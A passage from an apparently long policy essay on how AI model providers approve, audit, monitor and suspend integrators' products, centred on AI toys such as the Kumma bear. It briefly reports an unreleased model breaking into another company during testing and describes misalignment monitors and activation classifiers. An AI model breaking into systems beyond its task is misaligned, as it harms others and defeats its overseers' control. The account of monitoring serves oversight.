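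- On November 9, 2022 it stopped requiring them to register apps at all, and said it would look for violations with automated and manual monitoring.

Under the October rules, developers still sent OpenAI a short recording and named their target users. They also confirmed that they complied with the policy and were sending end-user IDs, codes that distinguish one user of an app from another. But developers could launch before anyone at OpenAI had looked at the app, so OpenAI was no longer approving apps before launch.

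The changelog describes the October change as a move to an "outcomes-based approach" but doesn't explain why OpenAI made it. Slow reviews were probably part of the reason. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled long waits under the old system, despite its two-day target. The number of apps was also growing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after ending registration.

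Developers had mixed feelings about the change. One in the same thread liked the speed but worried about spending months on an app and then learning they had misread the rules. Under the old system, the developer would have learned this before launch, though still after building the app.

Ending registration may have been a bigger loss than ending the wait for approval. A register costs little to keep and doesn't delay anyone. OpenAI could have used one to look up every toy maker on its platform as soon as the first talking bear caused trouble.

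### What providers approve now

OpenAI still requires approval for some uses. Its policy of November 20, 2026 forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), required approval for national security and intelligence uses but not for law enforcement in general. Routers and other intermediaries now need approval too, but a business does not need it just because its app uses an OpenAI model.

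OpenAI can also make exceptions to some of its other restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

The most detailed criteria are for governments. OpenAI considers whether a government respects individual rights and has meaningful oversight, but an eligible government still needs approval for the particular use. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. It allows some uses in military targeting, but examines more closely how near the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

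Approval can come with continuing supervision. In one national security agreement, OpenAI kept full discretion over its safety systems, provided the model through the cloud and kept staff with security clearances involved. A provider can learn much more this way than a reviewer could from a form, but it would be far too expensive to do for ordinary products such as homework apps.

OpenAI compares its decisions about governments to common law, in which earlier cases guide later ones. It plans to share these precedents within the company but has not promised to publish them. Some must stay secret, but that will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI treats similar customers alike.

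Cybersecurity has a separate system, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI began a pilot in February, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was adding tiers that gave stronger tools to customers who passed more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on work such as vulnerability research. Anthropic had been stricter with one of its own models, which it considered too dangerous to release widely.

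Verification alone does not control what a customer does next. OpenAI combined verification with misuse monitoring and limits on approved uses for a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It had trained this model mainly to refuse security work less often, not to be more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

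These programmes mostly approve customers and uses, not finished products. A security company with access to a cyber model could still build a badly designed product on it. But the programmes show that providers are willing to make customers wait when they consider the danger serious enough. OpenAI also reviews developers' plugins, even small ones, before users can install them. Each plugin must have a published privacy policy and collect only the data it needs. OpenAI does not require such a review for products that run on its API, such as a talking toy bear.

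### Signing up to make a toy

For a report published in March 2026, PIRG tested how much providers ask of developers who want to make products for children. Its researchers tried to get developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. According to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", a fairly strong sign that they planned to make AI toys.

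Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when researchers sought access to models from five providers, only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The other four asked for little more than basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

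OpenAI replied that its policies protect minors, that it acts against developers who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm. This is a fair point, because PIRG tested sign-up and not what a provider might notice later. Also, nobody sold the simulated bear to children. But a provider that doesn't ask at sign-up whether children will use a product has to infer this from the traffic, after children have started using it.

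Asking developers about their products at sign-up is useful only if the provider acts on the answers. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found sellers who claimed to use Gemini in at least five toys, though those claims may be false. A sign-up question would have caught honest toy makers and given Google a clearer reason to exclude those who lied.

Retailers have begun to do some of this work. Amazon removed some AI toys from its website and now requires brands to get approval before selling them (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that a few toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future. She wanted a transparent process involving child development experts.

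Amazon's approach also shows how crude approval can be. Fairplay listed Miko among the brands whose toys Amazon removed, although PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3. The toy was less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could turn its chatbot off entirely. Amazon could have distinguished the Miko 3 from the panda by reviewing products individually.

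A shop's approval can't replace the provider's, because the toy maker can sell elsewhere. Some governments have decided not to rely on either. California has banned making and selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years, starting January 1, 2027. New York's five-year ban, on toys aimed at children 12 and under, starts on February 22. While the bans last, approval matters less for these toys in those states, but it still matters for apps and for toys sold elsewhere.

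### When approval is worth the delay

Approving a product before launch can prevent the first injury, while monitoring usually detects a problem only after something has gone wrong. A product such as a toy is also easier to fix before the maker has shipped thousands of them and children have grown attached to it. The provider also learns who the users are through the approval process.

Reviewers approve some dangerous products and refuse some safe ones. The rarer dangerous products are, the more safe ones a reviewer refuses for each dangerous one stopped. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous products and wrongly refuses 5% of safe ones. If 2% of 1,000 ordinary business apps are dangerous, the reviewer stops 16 of the 20 dangerous apps and refuses 49 safe ones. If 30% of 1,000 AI toys are dangerous, the same reviewer stops 240 of the 300 dangerous toys and refuses 35 safe ones.

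These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share for toys. Two of PIRG's seven toys failed badly, but seven is a small sample. Still, the calculation is a good argument for reviewing toys, companion apps and therapy apps, and leaving most other products alone. Klyman warns that strict enforcement of usage policies can block beneficial uses, and reviewing every product would do this on a large scale.

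Delay hurts small integrators most, because a large company can pay its staff while it waits, but a start-up may run out of money. A provider could reduce this harm by advising developers before they build. Developers asked OpenAI for this under the old system. In *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, one wanted to know whether a storytelling app with fantasy violence would pass. An early answer couldn't guarantee approval, but it could save a developer months of work on an app that had no chance.

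Favouritism is harder to prevent. A provider can hold back a competitor's product without refusing it, by delaying the decision. A deadline for decisions would help. For the riskiest products, an outside laboratory could run the tests so that the provider only had to check the results. Neither measure would stop a provider from writing criteria that favour its own products.

A provider should set limits when it approves a product and let the integrator change the prompt freely within them, because approving every change could also increase the provider's liability, as the franchise cases suggest.

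### A tutor that becomes a companion

Products change after approval, often within weeks. Suppose a provider approves an app that helps 11- to 14-year-olds with maths. The app steers them back to their homework if they change the subject, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The reviewer tests it with wrong answers, rude messages and a few attempts to change the subject, and it passes.

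Six months later the company adds a companion mode. The tutor now remembers the child's friends and worries, chats in the evenings, and sends a message if the child hasn't opened the app for two days. The company uses the same model and API account, and may have needed only a new system prompt and a database to store memories.

The first review is nearly useless for this part of the app because it checked that the tutor kept to maths, and the companion mode exists to talk about other things. A new review should include conversations lasting an hour or more, since the toys' filters weakened over long conversations. Testers should also pretend to be a child who mentions self-harm, one who wants to keep the conversations secret from her parents, and one who tries to say goodbye. The companion should fail the review if it makes the child feel guilty for leaving.

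The maths tutor can stay available during the review because it hasn't changed. The company only has to keep the companion mode switched off. If the company launched the mode first and told the provider afterwards, the provider would have to decide whether to take away something children already liked.

Whether the companion mode needs a new review depends largely on how the provider worded the original approval. If it approved "an education app", the company could argue that a friendly tutor is still educational. If it approved maths help for a stated age group, without memory or unprompted messages, the companion mode clearly needs a new review. OpenAI words its exceptions in this narrower way.

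A sensible rule for reviewing changes to a product would be based on whether the change affects who uses the product, what they use it for, or how much harm it could do.

| Change to an approved product | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Younger or more vulnerable users | New review |
| New purpose, such as companionship or health advice | New review of that feature |
| Lasting memory, unprompted messages or much longer conversations | New review, with long test conversations |
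| New powers, such as using a camera or spending money | New review of those powers |
| Weaker filters, or fine-tuning of the model | New review of the safeguards |
| New version of the underlying model | Repeat the original tests, and review only if results get worse |
| Bug fixes, new colours or minor rewording of the prompt | No review, but the integrator keeps a record |

When the provider, rather than the integrator, decides to replace a model, the provider should pay for the repeat tests. The replacement may change thousands of products at once, and the integrators may have had no choice about the timing. The provider could store the original test conversations and run them automatically on the new model before the switch.

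An integrator could also turn a tutor into a companion gradually. In the first month the tutor asks about the child's day, in the second it remembers the answer, and in the third it asks how the argument with her best friend turned out. Each update looks too small to review. The provider should compare the product with the version it last approved, not with last month's version. Approval for children's products should also expire after a year or so, even if the integrator reports no changes.

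All of this relies on integrators to report their changes honestly. Some will not, and others won't realise that a new feature matters, so a provider that approves products still has to check them after launch.

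## Audit rights and the monitoring of traffic

A provider can check a product after launch in three ways. It can audit the product by examining the integrator's settings, test results and complaints. It can monitor traffic, meaning the requests sent to the model and its replies. Or it can test the finished product as a customer would, for example by buying a talking bear and chatting with it.

Monitoring is the easiest place to start, because the traffic already passes through the provider's machines. But it often gives a poor picture of the product a child uses.

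### What each check can find

If a child asks a talking toy bear how to light a match and the model explains, the provider's logs will contain the exchange even if the toy maker's own filter deleted the answer before the bear could speak it. The provider may then worry about an answer the child never heard. The logs can also look harmless when the product isn't, because the toy maker may send some requests to another company's model, or advertise the bear for three-year-olds without mentioning age in the system prompt.

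A tester who buys the bear sees the same packaging and hears the same replies as a customer, but can hold only a limited number of conversations. If the bear gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200, a tester who holds 20 conversations has about a 10% chance of hearing it, and would need about 600 for a 95% chance. At that rate, the logs of 100,000 real conversations would contain about 500 examples, though the provider would still have to recognise them.

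An audit is the best way to find out why a product fails. It may reveal that a toy maker turned off a filter because it made its talking bear slow to answer, or that the company received forty complaints about knives and answered none of them. But audits are slow and depend on accurate records. An integrator can show the auditor a well-written safety procedure that its staff never follow.

| What the provider wants to know | Traffic | Product test | Audit |
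|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator's instructions to the model | Yes, if the provider may read them | No | Yes |
| What the integrator's own filters block | No | Partly | Yes |
| How old the users are | Only from clues in the text | No | Yes, if the integrator keeps records |
| How the integrator advertises the product | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether rare failures occur | Yes, if the provider recognises them | Seldom | Only if someone recorded them |
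| Whether the integrator ignores complaints | No | No | Yes |

A provider can learn more by combining a product test with its logs. A tester could say something odd to the bear, such as "my purple giraffe collects spoons", and the provider could then search its logs for that sentence. Comparing the model's reply with what the bear said aloud would show what the toy maker's filter had changed. The search would affect other people's privacy very little, because the provider would be looking for its own tester's words.

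Google could use the same method to check the toy sellers' claims that their products use Gemini. Finding the sentence would confirm a claim, but not finding it would be weaker evidence against one, since the toy might have transcribed the sentence incorrectly or reached Gemini through another company.

### What the contracts allow

Google has the clearest right to test an integrator's product. Its general API terms (Google, 2021) let it monitor how developers use its APIs, including by "accessing and using your API Client", meaning the developer's app. Developers must not interfere with this monitoring, and Google can suspend them without notice if it reasonably believes they have broken the terms. Users of the Gemini API must also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (Google, 2026), under which apps with looser safety settings may need Google's review and approval.

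These terms would let Google test a toy by talking to it, but they do not specifically require the toy maker to share test results or the complaints it receives. Google's terms for advertising software are slightly stronger, because they let Google inspect an app's user interface and audit its API activity "at any time".

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" about whether they follow the usage policy. Anthropic can ask them to verify who they are and what they use the service for, and can suspend a customer who refuses. But the terms set no deadline for an answer, don't list the records that Anthropic may see, and give it no right to test the product or send in an auditor. Customers must promptly tell Anthropic if they think somebody has broken into their account, but the terms don't require the same notice when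 a customer learns that its product has hurt a child.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 let OpenAI use customers' content to enforce its policies, and suspend customers who broke them. The sections on customers' obligations, security and suspension gave OpenAI no right to inspect customers' apps. Under a clause headed "Audit Reports", a customer could ask once a year for an independent auditor's latest report on OpenAI's own security. A revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

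OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November, give it more power over products inside ChatGPT than over products on its API. OpenAI may test the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, and may review outside apps that connect to ChatGPT, though it accepts no obligation to do so. The API section gives it no such right. API customers must follow OpenAI's documentation, but much of the safety material in it is advice. For example, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that integrators try to break their own apps before users do, and give users an easy way to report problems to a human.

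None of these contracts would give a provider a reliable way to examine the toy maker's records. Anthropic's clause comes closest, and a determined provider could probably use it to get a lot of information, since a toy maker that depends on the model will want to keep its supplier happy. But a small toy maker wouldn't know in advance what the provider might demand, and the provider would have to argue about each document while the toy was still on sale.

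### What a workable audit clause would contain

Model providers could base an audit clause on the detailed one in Meta's Platform Terms, which cover developers whose apps use data from Meta's products. Meta, or an outside auditor working for it, may audit a developer once a calendar year with at least ten business days' written notice. It can audit more often or with less notice in some cases, such as when it suspects that the developer has misused data or when the developer's company changes ownership.

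The developer must give the auditors access to its computer systems and records, and let them question knowledgeable staff. It must fix any problems they find as soon as reasonably practicable, and Meta can then audit it again. The developer pays for the audit if it reveals any breach. Meta can also demand a signed certification of compliance, which is much cheaper than an audit and makes a named representative responsible for what it says.

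Meta wrote the clause to protect data, so an auditor checking a toy would need to look at different things. In plain words, a model provider's version could read like this:

- We may audit your product once a year if it is for children, gives health advice or acts as a companion. We may audit any product if we have a credible report of serious harm, or if you haven't answered a safety question within ten business days.
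- The auditor may see your system prompt, filters, safety tests, safety complaints, advertising and any records of your users' ages. The auditor may not see your prices, your plans for new products or code that has nothing to do with safety.
- We will give you ten business days' notice, or one day if somebody may be in danger. We may buy and test your product at any time without telling you.
- An independent auditor will do the work and will tell us only which standards you failed and how. Nobody who works on our competing products may see the report.
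- We will pay for the audit. If it finds a serious breach, you will repay us up to a limit based on your sales.
- If a fault could seriously injure someone, you must fix it or switch off the feature within 48 hours. You have 30 days to fix other faults, and the auditor will then repeat the tests you failed.

The numbers are debatable. The 48-hour limit exists because ordinary contract deadlines are too slow for a dangerous product. Anthropic's terms, for example, give a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before Anthropic can end the contract over it, though Anthropic can suspend access sooner.

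Who pays for audits affects how often they happen and how fair they are. If the integrator always pays, the provider can burden a small rival with audits at no cost to itself. If the provider always pays, it has a reason to audit as little as possible. Meta's rule avoids both problems, but under it a two-person start-up that made a minor mistake could face a bill larger than its annual revenue. The draft therefore limits repayment to serious breaches and caps the amount.

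The clause should set standards for the product and leave the methods to the toy maker, to reduce the liability risk seen in the franchise cases. The contract should also state that passing an audit does not guarantee safety, although this might not protect a provider that audited carelessly.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier that scores each request or reply. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that scan use of the Gemini API for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk level. It may also hold back a reply while it runs further checks, and the user sees no part of a reply that fails.

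Providers can monitor traffic with tools other than classifiers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about ChatGPT, lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching can recognise a known illegal image but not newly written text.

The provider then has to work out whose behaviour the classifier has flagged. All of a toy maker's traffic appears to come from the toy maker unless each request carries a safety identifier that distinguishes one family from another. To create one, the toy maker converts a family's account number into a fixed string of characters, which it sends with every request from that family. OpenAI can then see that two flagged requests came from the same household without learning the family's name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products where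 individual users interact with a model, but does not require them.

If an integrator leaves out user identifiers, OpenAI may be able to respond to one abusive user only by acting against the integrator's whole account. Identifiers let OpenAI block that user alone, although it can't currently reverse such a block. Integrators that use an intermediary can face the same risk. OpenRouter warns that requests without a user identifier share one identity, so one person's violation can affect everybody on the account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its gateway passes identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

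These identifiers are better for finding malicious users than for protecting children. A four-year-old who hears about matches from a toy bear hasn't abused anything. Three siblings may also share the bear's one identifier, which doesn't include their ages. Blocked users can open new accounts, which OpenAI asks integrators to prevent.

Still, the codes could help a provider tell a bad user from a bad product. If a hundred flagged conversations all come from one identifier, the toy maker probably has one user who is trying to make the bear fail. If they come from a hundred different families, that suggests a problem with the bear itself. The provider should write to the toy maker in both cases, but ask for a change to the product only in the second.

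Providers also look for patterns across an account. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. But the system is aimed at suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, for which OpenAI currently blocks identifiers, so it might never flag a toy bear that talks about kitchen knives.

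Coverage can even depend on which OpenAI interface a developer uses. OpenAI runs a separate system for detecting misalignment, which means a model acting against the wishes of the people it works for. The system monitors requests made through the Responses API but not through Chat Completions, although other safety checks still cover Chat Completions.

People review traffic after software has flagged it. At Google, authorised employees may confirm or correct the classifier's decision, and a project with repeated suspicious activity may get a manual review. Google may then email the developer to ask what the product is for. Human review is probably the most valuable step for catching an unsuitable toy, because a reviewer who reads "you are a cuddly bear who loves bedtime stories" in a system prompt can guess that the users are children, and the developer's answer can confirm it.

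A provider can also study traffic without reading individual conversations. In privacy-preserving aggregation, software sorts conversations by topic, removes identifying details and reports only groups above a minimum size. Staff might learn that 60% of an account's conversations are bedtime stories, but not what any child said. If the account belongs to a company that signed up to build a bank's help desk, the provider has good reason to ask what product it is selling. But the minimum size that protects privacy also hides rare events, so aggregation is better at detecting an undeclared toy than a single dangerous conversation, such as one with a child about matches.

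Aggregation can also remove information that a provider needs to supervise products. Under its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data such as how heavily customers used its models, but not the customers' content. It might have been able to tell from this data that a toy built on its models was selling well, but not what the toy was saying.

### How well monitoring works and what it costs

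OpenAI admits that its misalignment monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Neither its guide to safety checks nor Google's guide to abuse monitoring gives error rates, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the systems catch most violations or only a few.

Providers could measure how well their monitoring works fairly easily. They could pay testers to hold a few thousand conversations, some of them dangerous, with real products and count how many the monitoring flagged. They could also publish the share of flagged conversations that reviewers found to be harmless. It would be best to report results separately for each type of product, because a classifier that recognises bomb-making instructions may be bad at detecting a toy bear telling a child to keep secrets from her mother.

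*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that new monitoring at OpenAI used roughly 20% extra computing power, which is the best-known figure for how much monitoring needs. This monitoring relies on activation classifiers, which examine the numbers inside a model as it works, not just the text it produces. They sample every token (a word or part of a word) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

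OpenAI built this system after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. It made the monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. Since August 7 it had also monitored all tool use by Astra, which was still unreleased. The 20% was therefore the overhead of monitoring OpenAI's own most capable models, mostly in training, and should not be used as an estimate for checking what toys and other integrators' products say.

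Even if monitoring integrators did cost that much, a provider wouldn't need to monitor them all equally. If toys, companions and therapy apps made up 5% of its traffic, monitoring only those would add about 1% to its computing bill. Human reviewers would cost extra. An alarm after 30 minutes would come too late for the child with the match, so the provider would still need a faster filter on the replies.

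### Traffic the provider cannot read

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the conversations that a human reviewer would need. OpenAI makes customers with this arrangement responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This is reasonable for a hospital with its own compliance staff, but much less reasonable for a small toy company that may not know what to look for.

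The promise has exceptions. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for zero data retention, and may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that people don't normally read. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag, and have staff review it, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, which probably wouldn't include an unsuitable teddy bear.

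OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how Private Safety Processing, the system the company was testing in August, is meant to work. Conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, where automated checks can compare several of them. OpenAI learns only the type of problem and how serious it is. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it, and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

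This could work well for products like therapy apps, whose users have strong reasons to want privacy. The checks could count the conversations in which an app encourages self-harm and report the total to the provider. If the total rose, the provider could send an auditor. But OpenAI designed the system to detect serious misuse and agents that exceed their instructions, so the system would need new classifiers to judge whether a product suits its users.

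A customer that controls the storage might also delete or alter an embarrassing conversation. To guard against this, the provider could keep a digital fingerprint of each conversation, which would reveal nothing about its content but would let an auditor detect changes. The customer would have to agree, because even a fingerprint is a kind of record.

Cloud hosting creates a similar gap, since some hosts don't share customers' text with the model provider. A contract can partly fill this gap. Under the 2024 terms, Anthropic couldn't read customers' content on Google's cloud, but those customers had to answer its reasonable requests for information. Audit rights are therefore most valuable where a provider can't monitor traffic, and a provider that gives up access to the traffic should ask for stronger audit rights in return.

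Data protection law limits monitoring but does not forbid it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data must have a lawful reason and collect no more than it needs. A provider often handles the data on the integrator's behalf, and must then normally follow the integrator's instructions. The regulation then gives the integrator a right to audit the provider, but gives the provider no such right over the integrator.

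A provider that wants to check products for safety should write that purpose into the contract, tell the integrator what it will read, remove names where it can, and delete the data on schedule. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and replies for 55 days to detect violations, while OpenAI usually keeps them for at most 30. The longer period gives Google more time to investigate a parent's complaint, but also leaves more private conversations for someone to steal. Deleting children's conversations sooner, except those needed for an open complaint, seems better than keeping them all for longer.

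### When the supplier is also a competitor

Integrators have commercial secrets to protect as well as their users' privacy. A company that sells a coding assistant may have spent a year refining its system prompt and tests, and the provider may sell a coding assistant too. Providers' contracts do little to reassure integrators. Anthropic's customers may not use its services to build a competing product without approval, and developers who build on Google's models must acknowledge that Google may compete with them.

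Confidentiality terms help a little. Under them, Anthropic must treat customers' prompts and outputs as confidential, use them only for purposes under the contract, and share them only with people who need to know. Passing a customer's prompt to the team building a rival product would surely break those terms, but the customer might never find out. Even an honest employee who has audited a rival's product will remember what made it good.

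The best solution to this problem is an independent auditor, who would see the prompt and the complaints and report only the failures to the provider. OpenAI already accepts a similar arrangement for its own systems, in which customers read an auditor's report instead of inspecting its security themselves. An integrator that uses models from several providers could send them all the same report, which would save money and avoid repeat audits of the same product.

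But auditors have an incentive to please whoever hires them. If the toy maker picks and pays the auditor, it can look for a lenient one. If the provider picks, the auditor may be harsh on the provider's rivals to keep the work. A provider could publish a list of qualified auditors and have one chosen at random for each audit, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. It could then buy a few of the products that passed and test them to check the auditors' work.

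A full audit would be excessive for most products. The provider could instead send the integrator a set of test conversations to run on its own system, and receive only the scores. This is inexpensive and keeps secrets safe, but a dishonest integrator could run the tests on a better-behaved version of the product. If anyone can buy the product, a few unannounced purchases to test it would discourage that. For medical software sold only to hospitals, an auditor would have to visit.

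An app's terms of use might also forbid testing, and a tester may have to accept them to use the app. Meta has developers agree that an app's terms don't bind Meta, even if Meta's staff click "agree". A model provider could include the same clause in its own terms for developers.

### An audit right that nobody uses

Under Anthropic's and Google's terms, a party doesn't give up a right by delaying its use. A provider could therefore leave an audit clause unused for five years and then invoke it on the day a parent sends in a recording of the bear. The clause is useful even if it sits unused, because without it the provider would have to negotiate for the toy maker's records in the middle of an emergency, and its only leverage might be the threat of cutting off the product.

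An audit right that is never used does little to prevent the emergency, though. Suppose a good filter costs a toy maker $10,000 a year, and being caught by an auditor without it would cost the company $100,000 in repairs and lost sales. On money alone, the toy maker should buy the filter only if the chance of an audit is above 10% a year. If it knows the provider never audits anyone, even a much larger penalty won't change its decision.

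An audit right can also count against the provider. After an injury, the family's lawyer will ask why a company that could have examined the bear chose not to. Courts sometimes give trademark owners credit just for keeping a right to inspect their licensees, but a court deciding whether a provider was careless would have little reason to do the same.

A provider doesn't have to audit every product. It could audit a few children's products at random each year, along with any product that has several serious complaints, and publish how many audits it carried out and how many products failed. Integrators could then judge how likely they were to be audited, and the provider would find it embarrassing to let the number of audits fall to zero.

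## Suspending and revoking access

If an audit reveals a dangerous product, the provider can write to the integrator, limit what the product does, or stop serving it altogether. Cutting off access is one of the fastest controls available, but also one of the most damaging when the provider gets it wrong.

### Steps short of revocation

In a warning, the provider tells the integrator which standard the product failed and when it expects a repair. Warnings suit faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone before the repair, such as a homework app having no way to report bad answers, but they are no use with an integrator that ignored the last one.

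A feature limit removes the dangerous part of a product and leaves the rest. The provider might withdraw fine-tuning, impose a stricter filter or cap the length of conversations. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) found an example of a cap when they tested toys for PIRG's *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Miko 3, a small robot, kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next. They thought this probably made it duller, but that it also left fewer ways for an unsuitable topic to come up.

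A rate limit restricts how many requests an integrator can send in a given time. It slows down someone who is producing spam in bulk, and it can limit a new integrator's traffic until the provider knows it better. It does little to fix an unsafe product. If a toy bear gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200, cutting its traffic from 100,000 conversations to 10,000 still leaves about 50 dangerous ones.

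Suspension stops the service until the integrator meets certain conditions. It is appropriate when a product could seriously injure someone and no narrower step would prevent it, or when the integrator won't answer questions about a serious complaint. Revocation is for integrators that lied about their product, built it for a forbidden purpose, or keep failing after several chances to improve.

The provider needn't take these steps in order. A company that sells ransomware shouldn't get a warning first. The provider also has to choose whether to suspend one of the integrator's products or all of them. It can suspend just one only if it can tell the products apart, which is a good reason to require a separate API key for each.

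### What PIRG found in Kumma

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by Singapore-based FoloToy. PIRG bought it in 2025 along with three other AI toys. One of the others couldn't hold an internet connection, so Murray and colleagues fully tested three. They asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult topics, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

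The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model through a web page. On GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In long conversations, it also explained sexual fetishes in detail. The researchers had raised the subject, and they admitted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but the toy kept introducing new fetishes by itself, including role play between teachers and students.

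Kumma gave the instructions for lighting a match, which ended with advice to blow it out like a birthday candle, after the researchers had switched it from OpenAI's model to one from Mistral, a French company. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) cited advice on finding and lighting matches when it reported OpenAI's response, but in this test OpenAI's model had only told the researchers where to find matches.

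Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and monitoring, and confirmed that nobody under 13 may use its models. PIRG reasonably wondered why other companies could then use those models in toys for younger children.

### Suspension and return

PIRG released its findings on November 13. CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the group it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and that PIRG announced this on November 14. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* reports that FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit of the whole range. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* presents the pause as the company's own choice and doesn't mention OpenAI's suspension.

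The toys were back on sale before the end of the month, after what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, said in Landymore's *Bear Market* that a week seemed rather short, but that it mattered more whether the toys behaved better.

It's less clear what the bear was running on. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, FoloToy's website said that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models that customers could choose. Both reports could be right, since the bear offered several models. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. The GPT-5.1 options suggest that it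 had, but FoloToy could also have reached the models through another company's account.

When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained fetishes or how to light a match (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). FoloToy said it had tightened its rules on topics and that owners could not switch off the new protections.

In a letter published by US Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2026), she and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked FoloToy why its safeguards had failed and what it had changed since. FoloToy had told the senators that it worked with TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, so they also asked whether TÜV Rheinland had tested an AI product before.

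Kumma did well again in November 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, Daily Voice reported.

### What the suspension achieved

OpenAI's monitoring may have flagged Kumma before PIRG did, but OpenAI has not said so, and the bear still ran on GPT-4o when the researchers bought it. It took a few people an hour with the $99 toy to find the problem. Providers should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report a product, and should not assume that nothing is wrong because their own systems have raised no alerts.

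OpenAI acted within about a day of the report, which is impressive, but the story was already in the news by then. A parent who emails a recording to a support address might wait much longer.

The suspension couldn't keep Kumma off the market because FoloToy had other model providers. FoloToy says its toys don't rely on any single provider by default. OpenAI also could do nothing about the match instructions, which came from Mistral's model. A provider can cut off only its own model, and an integrator that has prepared for this can replace it quickly.

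Providers could make suspensions harder to escape by telling each other about them. But a shared blacklist would also spread every mistake, and a company that one provider wrongly banned might be refused by the rest. It would be safer to share the evidence, such as the conversations in which a toy failed, and let each provider run its own tests.

Kumma improved soon after the suspension, but it is unclear whether the suspension was the reason. FoloToy had also dropped GPT-4o and upgraded its filters, and it knew that PIRG would test the bear again. By comparison, a toy rabbit from the Chinese company Alilo failed again a year after PIRG criticised it in December 2025, even though Alilo had announced a "rigorous and detailed review". OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investigating whether Alilo used its models, but it had no direct relationship with the company to suspend. Perhaps losing access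 frightened FoloToy more than bad publicity frightened Alilo, but two toys are far too few to tell.

OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, according to Harding, so parents couldn't know what FoloToy had to do to end it. One sensible condition would be passing a large test. If a toy gets through n conversations without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. FoloToy would have needed about 3,000 such conversations to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Many of them would need to be long, and the test would need to cover every model the owner could choose. Software could run most of the conversations within a week.

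### Mistaken suspensions

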